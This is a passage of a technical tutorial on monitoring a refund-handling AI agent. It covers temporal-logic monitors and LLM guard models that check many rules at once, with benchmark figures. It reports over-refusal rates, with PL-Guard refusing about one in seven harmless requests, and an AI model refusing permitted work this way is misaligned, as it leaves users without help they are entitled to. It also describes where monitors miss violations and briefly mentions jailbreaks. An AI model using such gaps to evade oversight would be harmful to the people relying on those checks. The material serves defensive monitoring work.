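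This method assumes that every run ends, so a payment still owed at the end counts as a violation. Once the automaton exists, Maggi and colleagues can update a run's status in constant time per event, regardless of the number of constraints. A plain global automaton would detect the conflict just as early, but it merges all the states from which the constraints can no longer all be satisfied into one failure state, so the shop couldn't see which rules were involved.

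#### Naming the rules that clash

*Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models* (Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues, 2011) adds a separate verdict for constraints that conflict. In its running example, a ship that moors must use its engine at some point, before or after mooring, and no ship may both sail and use its engine. If a ship moors and then sails without having used its engine, neither rule is permanently violated, but the ship can no longer satisfy both. The monitor marks these two rules as conflicting and leaves out a third rule, about the ship's draught, which the ship has already satisfied.

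The monitor also computes *recovery sets*, which are minimal groups of rules whose removal lets the remaining rules hold again. If two conflicts share a rule, removing that rule may resolve both. Recovery sets help diagnose conflicts, but a shop should not drop the fraud rule just because doing so would resolve the most conflicts.

Maggi and colleagues also applied the method to a week of ship-tracking logs from Thales, an electronics company. Software derived rules for each type of ship by testing candidates one at a time and keeping every one that no ship in the logs had permanently violated. The resulting rules for dredgers include a group that conflicts as soon as a dredger drops anchor. The example doesn't show how common such conflicts are, but it shows that rules learned from logs can be incompatible even when each one fits the data, which is a risk for anyone learning an agent's rules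 from its past logs.

#### Rules about other rules

The first papers on coloured automata described a procedure without fully proving it correct. De Giacomo and colleagues later proved it correct using LDLf, a logic that adds regular expressions to LTL on finite traces. LDLf can describe which unfinished traces could still satisfy a formula, which ordinary LTL on finite traces can't do in general. To construct this description, we take the formula's automaton, mark every state from which a run can still reach an accepting state, much as in the refund example, and translate the result back into LDLf. Each monitoring verdict can then be written as an LDLf formula.

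Engineers can then write *metaconstraints*, which are constraints about the verdicts on other constraints. De Giacomo and colleagues develop three types, which the shop might use as follows:

- A *contextual* constraint applies only while another constraint has a given verdict. While the payment promise is unfulfilled, for instance, the agent may not close the customer's ticket.
- A *compensation* constraint takes effect after a permanent violation. If the agent pays after a fraud flag, it must report the payment to the fraud team.
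- A *preference* states which of two conflicting constraints the agent should satisfy. If the payment promise and the fraud rule conflict, the fraud rule wins.

The preference serves the same purpose as the priority rankings described earlier, but it applies only after a conflict has arisen. That is also a convenient time for the shop to log the conflict.

### Continuing after a violation

After a rule has failed, the monitor has to do something with it for the rest of the run. Maggi and colleagues describe three strategies. Suppose the fraud team flags a request and the agent then pays it three times:

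| Strategy | Treatment of the broken fraud rule | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The monitor stops checking it | 1 |
| Reset | It returns to its initial state | 1 |
| Skip | It returns to its state just before the violation | 3 |

Resetting counts only one violation because the initial state has no record of the flag, so the second and third payments aren't treated as violations. The resetting variant of TRAC has the same weakness because it restores the original formula after each violation. One remedy is to have the labeller report "flag" at every step while the request remains flagged, instead of only when the flag arrives. Maggi and colleagues don't consider any strategy best in general, but skipping is clearly better for the fraud rule.

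If the monitor blocks the forbidden payment, the rule hasn't been broken, and the monitor must not update its state as if the money had moved. Kahani and colleagues therefore keep two traces. The accepted trace leaves out blocked events, and later checks use only this trace. The audit trace records every event, including blocked ones, for a reviewer to read.

### The price of tracking everything

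If each of K constraints needs an automaton with m states, separate monitors need K × m states in total, but a combined automaton may need up to m^K. For 20 constraints with three states each, separate monitors need 60 states and a combined automaton may need up to about 3.5 billion.

The larger number is an upper bound, because a run can't reach every combination of states. In the ship example, the three automata have 4, 3 and 3 states, which allows 36 combinations, but the coloured automaton has only 12 states. The number m can also be large, because in De Giacomo and colleagues' construction the automaton for a single formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

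One way to limit the growth is to group the constraints by the facts they mention. If the 20 constraints fall into four groups of five, and no two groups share a fact, the engineers can build four automata with at most 3⁵ = 243 states each, or 972 in total. These still detect every joint violation that a single automaton would, as long as facts from different groups can be true at the same step and aren't linked in some hidden way. Any continuation that satisfies one group can then be merged with one that satisfies another. In the shop, "pay" appears in many constraints, so one group will probably be much larger than the rest.

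Another option is to postpone the search for minimal conflicting groups, which can also take exponential time because there can be exponentially many of them. Maggi and colleagues suggest searching only when a run reaches a conflict, then storing the answer for other runs. In their early experiments, only a few constraints were undecided at once, which kept the search small. They left testing this on large real rule sets to future work.

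### Numerical margins

The daily cap is hard to track with any of these automata, because a monitor counting in whole dollars would need a separate state for every total from $0 to $10,000. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) handles such limits more naturally, because its basic statements are inequalities about quantities that change over time. It also assigns each formula a *margin*, often called its robustness. A positive margin means that the system satisfied the formula with room to spare, and a negative margin measures how badly the system violated it. When the shop has paid $9,600, the cap has a margin of 10,000 − 9,600 = $400.

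For a conjunction, the margin is the smallest of the individual margins. "Always" likewise takes the minimum over time, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. Taking the minimum for a conjunction is sensible if the shop only wants to know whether any constraint is violated, since the result is negative exactly when at least one margin is negative. But it summarizes several violations poorly, because it reflects only the smallest margin.

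Suppose one rule limits unapproved refunds to $500 and another requires a reply within 60 minutes. In both of these runs, the agent pays $700 without approval:

| Run | Refund margin | Reply margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply after 50 minutes | −200 | +10 | −200 |
| Reply after 90 minutes | −200 | −30 | −200 |

The first run breaks one rule and the second breaks two, but their joint margins are the same. An engineer who looked only at the minimum would miss the late reply, and fixing that reply would not improve the joint margin.

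The minimum also depends on the choice of units, because it compares dollars with minutes as if they were the same thing. If the shop records refunds in thousands of dollars, the refund margin in the second run becomes −0.2 and the minimum becomes −30. The late reply now looks like the worst failure, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units. The refund margin becomes −200/500 = −0.4 and the reply margin −30/60 = −0.5, so the late reply still counts as the worse failure. The shop may well disagree, since the refund lost it money and the late reply only annoyed a customer. Choosing a scale means judging how serious each violation is compared with the others, so someone should choose it deliberately. For detecting simultaneous violations, it is simpler to keep the whole list of margins and use the minimum only for the any-violation alarm.

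### Running many monitors at once

Twenty rules and 5,000 open requests require 100,000 monitors, because each request needs its own copy for every rule. Updating one monitor takes little compute, but checking all 100,000 after every event would be wasteful. RV-Monitor, a tool that generates monitors from formal specifications, creates a monitor instance for each relevant object and sends each event only to the instances it concerns. In this example, a flag on one request would reach at most 20 monitors. When RV-Monitor checks many properties at once, they can share the tables used to look up those instances.

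The rules themselves also overlap. The fraud rule and the silence rule both depend on whether anyone has flagged the request, so a monitor can check this once and use the result for both. R2U2, a monitoring system developed for aircraft and spacecraft, evaluates repeated subformulas only once.

For a language-model agent, labelling facts probably takes far more computation than updating formulas. An update takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a language model may have to read a long conversation to decide whether a message leaks data. The shop should therefore label each fact once per step and use the result for every rule that depends on it. Alamdari and colleagues note that progression also allows *lazy evaluation*, in which the monitor evaluates only the parts of a formula that can still affect the verdict. For example, after a manager has approved a refund, the approval rule is True,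 and the monitor no longer has to check the fact "large" for that rule.

Low-overhead monitors make it easier to add rules, but the quality of the alarms depends on the quality of the rules. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem for Java. Earlier researchers had published many formal specifications of how programs should use Java's standard library, but nobody had studied on a large scale how well these find bugs. The team monitored 182 manually written specifications and 17 automatically mined ones while running more than 18,000 manually written tests.

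A longer version of the study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs?*, counts a specification as effective only if it catches true bugs without raising too many false alarms. A monitor can apply a rule correctly and still raise an alarm about something harmless. The paper argues that an effective specification must capture common developer mistakes as well as the conditions for correct use.

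One of the refund agent's rules could cause such alarms. It requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else, so the agent would violate a literal formula every time it said hello first. The satisfiability check can't detect this problem, because the agent could satisfy the formula by skipping the greeting. The shop has to run the monitors on old conversations that people have already reviewed, check what triggers them, and rewrite the rules that mostly flag good behaviour.

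## Using language models to check many written rules

Temporal logic helps little with the privacy rule, because nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what a message reveals. For rules like this, the shop can use a *guard model*, a language model that reads the written rules and the agent's behaviour and reports which rules the agent has broken. The shop doesn't have to translate the rules into formulas, and it can change a rule by editing a sentence. But a guard can misjudge any rule, so with 20 rules it has 20 chances to make a mistake on every trace.

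### One call, twenty calls, or a filter first

The shop can give a guard all 20 rules in one call, make a separate call for each rule, or run a fast classifier on everything and pass only the suspicious cases to a slower model that reasons before it answers.

Separate calls take more computation because each one processes the trace again. Suppose the trace is 4,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process) and each of twenty rules takes 100. One call for all the rules processes 4,000 + 20 × 100 = 6,000 tokens, while twenty separate calls process 20 × 4,100 = 82,000. Much of this difference disappears if the system stores the processed trace and reuses it for every rule. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for a guard that asks a separate true-or-false question about each fact, with answers of at most a few tokens. The calls can also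 run in parallel, so twenty need not take much longer than one.

A bigger influence on waiting time is whether the guard writes out its reasoning. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, timed several guards on single cases, each with a list of rules:

| Guard | How it reaches a verdict | Average time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | Directly | 0.23 s | 70.2% |
| LPG-4B | Ten hidden reasoning steps | 0.75 s | 84.5% |
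| DynaGuard-8B | Directly | 1.30 s | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Written reasoning | 8.38 s | 71.1% |

DynaGuard is a guard that reads user-written rules and, in these tests, returns only "pass" or "fail". LPG is fast because it reasons in internal states that it feeds back to itself without turning them into words. These tests probably overstate its accuracy, because most of its lead comes from one of the two test sets, GuardSet-X, and LPG learned from other examples in that collection. On the other set, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%.

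A fast filter makes slow reasoning practical. If a classifier takes 0.23 seconds and passes 5% of cases to a model that takes 8.38 seconds, the average time per case is 0.23 + 0.05 × 8.38 = 0.65 seconds. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner. Smaller classifiers select the content it checks, and in some cases it runs in the background while the user already sees the answer. The shop could accept that delay for some messages, since it can apologize for a bad one, but it should hold payments until the check is complete.

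The reasoner can't catch violations that the filter drops. If the filter passes on 90% of violations and the reasoner detects 90% of those, together they catch only 81%. Engineers should therefore set the filter to pass on too much, because a false alarm at that stage only uses extra computing time. The filter only needs to detect whether any rule is violated, and the reasoner can then identify which rules.

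OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the written policy. A large retailer could probably collect that many examples for the privacy rule, but it would have none for a rule it introduced last week.

A guard that checks each rule in a separate call misses any exceptions that other rules make to it. If one rule forbids discussing another customer's order and a second lets parents ask about a child's order, separate calls will produce false alarms about parents, so the shop should send each rule together with its exceptions. Checking all 20 rules in a single call avoids this problem, but one malformed answer can lose all 20 verdicts.

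None of the designs replaces the satisfiability check, which finds conflicts, or the shared total, which the daily cap needs.

### Getting every verdict right

A guard can correctly flag a violation but name the wrong rule, or name one broken rule and miss another. *Exact-set accuracy* is the share of cases in which the guard judges every supplied rule correctly, so it is stricter than counting correct alarms.

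In October 2025, OpenAI published such a figure for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models that label text under policies the user supplies. In the test, the models received several policies at once for each text.

| Model | Exact-set accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
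| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

These low numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state how many policies the model had to judge. Suppose that it judges each policy correctly with probability p and that its errors are independent. Its exact-set accuracy on K policies is then p^K. An exact-set accuracy of 46.3% implies that p is about 86% if there were 5 policies, or 93% if there were 10. So a model that is right about each policy nine times out of ten can still get at least one policy wrong more often than not. On the refund agent's 20 rules, exact-set accuracy would be about 5% if p is 86% and 21% if p is 93%.

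Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. At one extreme, the model gets either all the policies right or all of them wrong on each text, so its accuracy on each policy is 46.3%. At the other, it makes a single mistake on 53.7% of texts, so with ten policies its average accuracy per policy is 1 − 0.537/10 = 94.6%. An ambiguous text will presumably cause several mistakes together, so the estimates of 86% and 93% are probably a little too high.

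#### AdaGuard and long lists of rules

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,000 cases, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. Most cases contain a record of an agent's actions, and 117 contain only a user's request. Their guard, AdaGuard, writes a short analysis and then lists any broken rules.

The training data contains variants that differ in one respect, such as the same actions under a changed permission, or the same policy with an agent that refuses instead of complying. This should teach the guard to compare the behaviour with the policy instead of reacting to whatever sounds dangerous. In the second stage of training, the guard also gets a higher reward for listing every violation than for listing only some of them.

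Half of the test cases contain no violation, so a guard that always reported no violation would have an exact-set accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 52.7%.

It is more useful to know how often a guard identifies the exact set of broken rules when at least one rule is broken. Feng and colleagues don't report this number, but it follows from their other figures. The largest AdaGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 82.2% of the 500 violating cases, or 411. Since 96.25% of its alarms were correct, it raised 427 alarms (411 / 0.9625), of which 16 were false. It therefore cleared 484 of the 500 harmless cases. Its exact-set accuracy was 77.1%, or 771 of all 1,000 cases. Subtracting the 484 harmless cases leaves 287 violating cases in which it identified exactly the right rules, or 57.4% of the 500.

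The same calculation works for the other guards:

| Guard | Accuracy on "any violation?" | False alarms (of 500) | Missed cases (of 500) | Exact-set accuracy, all cases | Exact-set accuracy, violating cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 16 | 89 | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 208 | 31 | 52.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 106 | 173 | 61.0% | 43.2% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 117 | 59 | 57.6% | 38.6% |

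The ranking depends on what the shop wants. GPT-5.2 missed the fewest violating cases, so it would be a reasonable choice if people reviewed every alarm, though they would have to review 208 false ones. AdaGuard was much better at naming rules, but in 411 − 287 = 124 cases it flagged a problem and gave the wrong list of rules.

Gemini's errors include 103 answers that failed the format check, about one in ten of its answers. At that rate, there is a real risk of losing a whole list to one malformed answer. A production system would presumably ask the model again.

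Jev, a commercial model, returns a separate probability for each rule, while AdaGuard and GPT-5.2 each write one list. The models differ in too many other ways for the table to show which approach is better.

These figures are also limited evidence of how well guards detect simultaneous violations. The published recall percentages (the share of broken rules that each guard found) fit a total of 683 broken rules across the 500 violating cases, or about 1.4 per case, so at least 317 of those cases must involve only one broken rule. AdaGuard-8B found 448 of the 683 and wrongly named 79 rules, while GPT-5.2 found 534 and wrongly named 675. A guard has to find every broken rule to get a simultaneous violation right, so its score on those cases is probably lower than its overall score, but the paper doesn't break down the results by the number of rules broken.

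AdaGuard also had an advantage because its training cases came from the same process as the test cases. On DynaBench, a separate set of 543 cases that accompanies DynaGuard, AdaGuard-8B had an exact-set accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 82.9% for GPT-5.2. DynaBench's recall figures are consistent with exactly one broken rule per violating case, so the benchmark hardly tests simultaneous violations. All of these results come from single runs.

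#### Does a longer list make the guard worse?

AdaGuard-8B had an exact-set accuracy of 77.2% on policies with 51 to 100 rules, almost the same as its overall score. This suggests that long lists of rules barely reduce accuracy, although Feng and colleagues warn that the cases with long policies also differ from the others in content.

Alamdari and colleagues ran a more controlled test and found that accuracy did fall as the number of constraints grew. They generated artificial traces in which every step mentions a random animal, shape, colour and number. They gave language models between 1 and 20 constraints on a trace of fixed length and asked for a verdict on each. A simple constraint required one event to occur and another to follow it later. A complex constraint was a tree of alternatives that 16 different sequences could satisfy. With more constraints, smaller models became noticeably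 less accurate on the simple ones. Frontier models handled the simple constraints well but became less accurate on the complex ones.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between one call per rule and one call for all rules, because the model and the length of the trace stay the same. Separate calls did better, at least for rules about the order of events.

The two results may be compatible. In a long AdaGuard policy, most rules are not broken and some are only padding, so a guard can do well by finding the few that matter. In the artificial test, each constraint holds with probability 0.5, so the model has to work out every answer. The refund agent is closer to AdaGuard in this respect, because it will satisfy most of its 20 rules on most requests.

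The constraints in the artificial test were also independent by design, so whether one held gave no information about the others. Real rules are related. For example, an impostor who gets past the identity check is likely to cause a privacy violation too. The experiment therefore measures how much harder it is to judge more constraints at once, but it can't show how well models recognize failures that tend to occur together.

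### Whether the guard uses the rules

A guard model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If the agent reads out another customer's address, the guard may flag this as generally unsafe without checking the privacy rule. This stops working when the shop writes a rule that differs from what the model generally treats as safe.

Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this by taking cases that violated a policy and deleting only the rules that the behaviour broke, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". The plain Qwen3-4B model changed its verdict accordingly in 64% of cases, and the version with written reasoning did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three trained specifically to apply user-written policies, did so in 36%.

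The comparison with plain Qwen3-4B can mislead. Even with the complete rules, the model answered "safe" far too often, so its F1 score was only 26.9% (F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are right). It will therefore also tend to answer "safe" after the deletion. The version with written reasoning is a fairer comparison, since its F1 score of 55.1% was close to DynaGuard's 56.6%, and the gap between 82% and 36% is large.

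Some of DynaGuard's apparent mistakes may also have been correct. Rule lists often overlap, and a message that breaks the privacy rule may also break a rule about professional conduct. If the labeller marked only the privacy violation, deleting the privacy rule would not make the message acceptable. This could explain part of DynaGuard's low score, but not why another model did so much better on the same cases.

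In a second test, Li, Zhao and Xiao changed only the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%, but roughly one in nine of its verdicts changed. Reordering the rules doesn't change what they forbid, so each changed verdict introduced or removed an error.

Both tests are easy to repeat. The shop can run the guard on 200 old conversations with known violations, putting the rules in several orders, then delete the rule that each conversation broke and run the guard again. This would be more informative than another point of accuracy on a public benchmark, because it uses the shop's own rules.

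### Rules about the order of events

Language models have particular trouble with rules such as the payment promise, where any amount of time can pass between the two events. In the same artificial tests, Alamdari and colleagues increased the gap between two events from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models started getting worse at a gap of about 10 steps and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models coped with the simple constraint but declined similarly on the complex one. Neither more precise wording nor adding the temporal-logic formula reliably helped.

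The other comparison used logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments in three simulated environments. In one group of auditors, language models read the log and the written constraints and reported violations directly. In the other, a language model only labelled the facts at each step, and TRAC, the progression monitor described earlier, computed the verdicts from those labels. The second group did better in all three environments, and small labelling models combined with TRAC even outperformed the largest models working alone.

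In the most informative variant, the judges received perfect labels, so they no longer had to interpret the log. This didn't reliably improve their scores. Their main difficulty was therefore keeping track of the rules over time, which the monitor does mechanically.

The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because Alamdari and colleagues used the same monitor, with perfect labels, to determine the correct answers. A judge therefore had to follow the monitor's conventions, including restarting a rule after each violation, and a sensible judge might count a second violation differently. The models in this comparison, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well over a year old, and newer models will probably do better on these logs. But there is little reason to use a large model for a check that a few lines of code can do perfectly when the labels are correct.

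The logic monitor should therefore keep checking the refund agent's payment promise, fraud rule and approval rule, while the guard checks the rules that depend on meaning. Some rules, such as "apologize before refusing a refund", need both, because a language model has to recognize the apology and the monitor can check the order.

### Guards that link rules together

So far, the guard has judged each rule on its own evidence, even when it reads all of them in one call. Sometimes the evidence of a violation is weak for each rule separately but strong when combined across several rules. Suppose a caller asks the agent to confirm the delivery address on his wife's account, and the agent drafts a reply that does so. One classifier gives the reply a score of 0.6 for leaking personal data, and another gives it 0.6 for helping an impostor. Neither score reaches the shop's alarm threshold of 0.7.

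*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines such scores using a *Markov logic network*, a model that turns weighted logical rules into probabilities. The two rules here are "if the reply leaks data, it is unsafe" and "if it helps an impostor, it is unsafe". For every combination of facts, the calculation takes the probability that the classifiers assign to it and multiplies that by e^w for each rule the combination satisfies, where w is the rule's weight. With w = 2.3, each satisfied rule multiplies the figure by about 10.

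| Leaks data? | Helps an impostor? | Probability from the scores | Weight if unsafe | Weight if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.36 × 100 = 36 | 0.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 × 100 = 24 | 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.24 × 100 = 24 | 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.16 × 100 = 16 | 0.16 × 100 = 16 |
| Total | | 1 | 100 | 21.16 |

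An "unsafe" reply satisfies both rules whatever the other facts are, so that column always has a factor of 100. A "safe" reply breaks one rule for each "yes" in its row. The probability that the reply is unsafe is the unsafe total divided by the sum of both totals:

100 / (100 + 21.16) ≈ 0.83

The alarm now goes off. If the impostor score were zero, the same calculation would give 100 / (100 + 46) ≈ 0.68, which is still below the threshold.

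R²-Guard also uses a direct "unsafe" score from a classifier that evaluates the text as a whole. The example sets this score to 0.5, so it multiplies both columns equally and cancels out. If it were 0.1, the final probability would be only about 0.34. The method also treats the two scores as separate pieces of evidence, so if both classifiers are responding to the street address, it counts the same clue twice.

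#### What the links add

Across six safety benchmarks, Kang and Li report an average AUPRC of 0.869 for R²-Guard and 0.816 for a system that uses the same classifiers and takes the highest score. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. R²-Guard scored higher on every benchmark, which is good evidence that linking categories helps. The extra step added at most about a tenth of a second to a run of 1.3 seconds.

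The results against *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to slip past a safety system, show a larger improvement but are less convincing. R²-Guard detected an average of 98.7% of the harmful prompts under attack, compared with 74.7% for the highest score. But the test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't measure how often harmless ones would be flagged. This matters because rules of the form "if this category applies, the text is unsafe" can only raise the final probability above the direct score, as the example illustrates. A guard that raises every prompt's score will catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones.

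The calculation considers every combination of facts. With 20 categories plus "unsafe", there are 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Kang and Li reduce this number by grouping logically linked categories into clusters and processing one cluster after another. Four clusters of five categories need only 4 × 2⁶ = 256 combinations. In their tests, clustering took 6% of the full calculation's inference time and had the same average accuracy. This method resembles the earlier technique of building separate automata for groups of constraints that share no facts.

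#### How weak scores add up

Combining evidence across many rules risks raising an alarm when no single rule gives much cause for concern. If each of 20 rules independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the probability that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which would set off an alarm with a 50% threshold. Splitting a broad rule into several narrower ones could also set off the alarm without any change in the agent's behaviour.

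Chatterji and colleagues noticed this problem while building PL-Guard, which combines facts in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain inputs. A language model first estimates the probability of each fact by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. ProbLog then applies the rules, multiplying the probabilities when a rule requires two facts. In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the model refuses. PL-Guard gives a probability of 0.867 that the model refused and 0.621 that the topic was harmless. Their product is 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard tells the model to answer.

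Two moderate scores can therefore produce a high or a low result, depending on whether the rule joins them with "or" or "and". Two independent scores of 0.6 give 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 with "or" and 0.6² = 0.36 with "and". Someone has to decide whether a leak and an impostor each make the reply unsafe or do so only together.

PL-Guard acts on the highest-scoring rule instead of the combined total, so weak scores can't add up to an alarm. This keeps the alarm stable when someone splits a rule, but it loses some of R²-Guard's gains. Two rules at 0.45 each would not trigger PL-Guard, although the chance that at least one is broken is about 70% if they are independent. Combining the evidence seems worthwhile with a handful of well-understood links, but with 20 loosely related rules, using the highest score is safer until someone has measured how the scores depend on each other.

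PL-Guard's results show a trade-off. Chatterji and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that often sound harmful:

| Method | Gave harmful help | Refused a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through 1 harmful answer and the judge let through 12, but PL-Guard refused 36 harmless requests, about one in seven, while the judge refused 13. That may be a good tradeoff for questions about weapons, but a shop that wrongly refused that share of its customers would soon get complaints.

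They also varied how detailed the policy was. Increasing it from 4 facts to 16 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%, but increasing it to 24 brought no further improvement. The drop in harmful answers amounts to only three prompts and the drop in needless refusals to five, so the experiment is only weak evidence that more detailed rules help.

#### When the links are wrong

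The guard misses violations when it lacks a relevant link or fact. In one case from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks how to get another person's official record. PL-Guard had no fact for "this record belongs to somebody else" or "the user has permission". It estimated a 6% chance that the request was harmful and an 11% chance that the answer was, then multiplied them to get 0.6%. The logic was correct, but the facts it needed were missing. Because every step is visible, Chatterji and colleagues could identify which facts to add, an advantage over a judge that only returns "safe". They also point out that the answer, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, was arguably fine.

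A false link causes false alarms instead. Suppose somebody adds the rule "if a message mentions fraud, it is unsafe" to the R²-Guard example, again with a weight of 2.3. The agent writes, "Our fraud team will call you tomorrow." The direct score is 0.2, and the classifier is 95% sure that the message mentions fraud. With no other rules, the false rule raises the probability that the message is unsafe from 0.20 to 0.63. Improving the classifier wouldn't help, because the message does mention fraud.

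Whether the system can correct a false link depends on how it sets the weights. Kang and Li offer two methods. One learns the weights from real labelled texts, where harmless messages about fraud would push the weight of the false rule towards zero. The other uses simulated scores and needs no labelled data. It performed about as well in their tests, but the rules in those tests were sensible. The simulation labels a case as unsafe whenever any category has a high score, and it discards cases that contradict the assumed links between categories, so a false link would look correct in the simulated data. The shop can start with simulated weights, but it should refit them once it has enough reviewed conversations.

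## Searching for joint violations in testing

Monitors and guards can report a joint violation only after the agent has committed one. Before deployment, testers can try to provoke such violations in a simulated shop, where a wrong payment costs nothing.

### Why ordinary test runs rarely find them

Suppose the agent breaks both the fraud rule and the approval rule in one run out of 10,000. Testers who replay ordinary requests will need 10,000 runs on average to see this once, and they have a 37% chance of not seeing it at all in 10,000 runs. At a minute per run, 10,000 runs take about a week of testing for one pair of rules.

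The failure may be rare only because the conditions that cause it rarely occur together. Suppose the fraud team flags 1% of requests, 2% of requests exceed $500, and the two are unrelated. Both conditions then hold for one request in 5,000. If the agent pays half of these without approval, it commits the simultaneous violation once in 10,000 requests. But a tester who writes flagged requests for $620 will need only two runs on average to see it.

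### Covering arrays

The tester usually doesn't know which conditions to combine. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, trying every combination takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests. *Combinatorial testing* instead uses a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t conditions appears at least once, for some small t. When t = 2, this is *pairwise* testing.

Here is a complete pairwise array for four conditions:

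| Test | Fraud flag | Over $500 | Customer mentions another person's order | Original card has expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first two columns, "no, no" appears in test 1, "no, yes" in test 2, "yes, no" in test 3, and "yes, yes" in tests 4 and 5. Every other pair of columns also contains all four combinations. The five tests therefore cover all 24 pairs of settings, while exhaustive testing would take 16 tests.

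The same construction works for more conditions. Let N be the number of tests, and let h be N/2, rounded up. Test 1 sets every condition to "no". Each condition is then "yes" in exactly h of the other N − 1 tests, and no two conditions have the same pattern. Any two conditions are both "yes" in at least one test, because h is more than half of N − 1. Their patterns differ but have the same number of "yes" entries, so each condition is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no".

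The number of conditions that fit is the number of ways to choose h tests from N − 1:

- 7 tests: 4 out of 6, which gives 15 patterns
- 8 tests: 4 out of 7, which gives 35 patterns

Kleitman and Spencer, and independently Katona, proved that no other construction fits more conditions into the same number of tests. The minimum for twenty conditions is therefore 8 tests. The manual for SageMath, a free mathematics program, has an example in *Covering arrays* that builds an array of that size and confirms that it covers every pair.

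The shop should also test each condition alone. In the table above, every flagged request has two other complications, so no test examines a fraud flag by itself. One condition can also prevent another from being tested. If the agent refuses flagged requests immediately, tests 3 and 5 may end before it has any reason to discuss the other person's order. Testers should check the traces to see whether the agent got far enough for each condition to matter.

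Testers also have to repeat the tests, because a language model can behave differently from run to run. If a pair of conditions causes a simultaneous violation 5% of the time, one run will probably miss it, while 100 runs will reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. Running 8 tests 100 times each takes 800 runs, still far fewer than 10,000.

### How many conditions a failure needs

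Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies to find how many conditions real failures needed. In one of those studies, on recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of 109 software flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause over 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

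Later work fits this pattern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. If so, testing all combinations of four to six conditions would catch nearly all failures. The number of tests stays manageable when each condition is yes-or-no. A rough rule from Kuhn and colleagues is that covering every combination of t conditions takes two or three times 2ᵗ tests, or 32 to 48 tests for combinations of four.

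This evidence covers only failures that somebody noticed. The medical study also left out 233 of the 342 recalls because their records didn't contain enough information to count the conditions, and those may well include the complicated failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers these objections. It reports several studies in which tests of four- to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but exhaustive testing is possible only for small systems.

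#### Whether this carries over to learned systems

The system closest to an AI agent in the 2004 paper is NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Pairwise testing found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether its planner found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Remote Agent was not a learned system, so even this comparison is loose.

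Kuhn and colleagues say their argument assumes that the software does not depend on complex sequences of events and that its variables have few possible values. Neither assumption holds for the refund agent, because its behaviour depends on the sequence of messages in a long conversation, and a customer can mention another person's order in countless ways.

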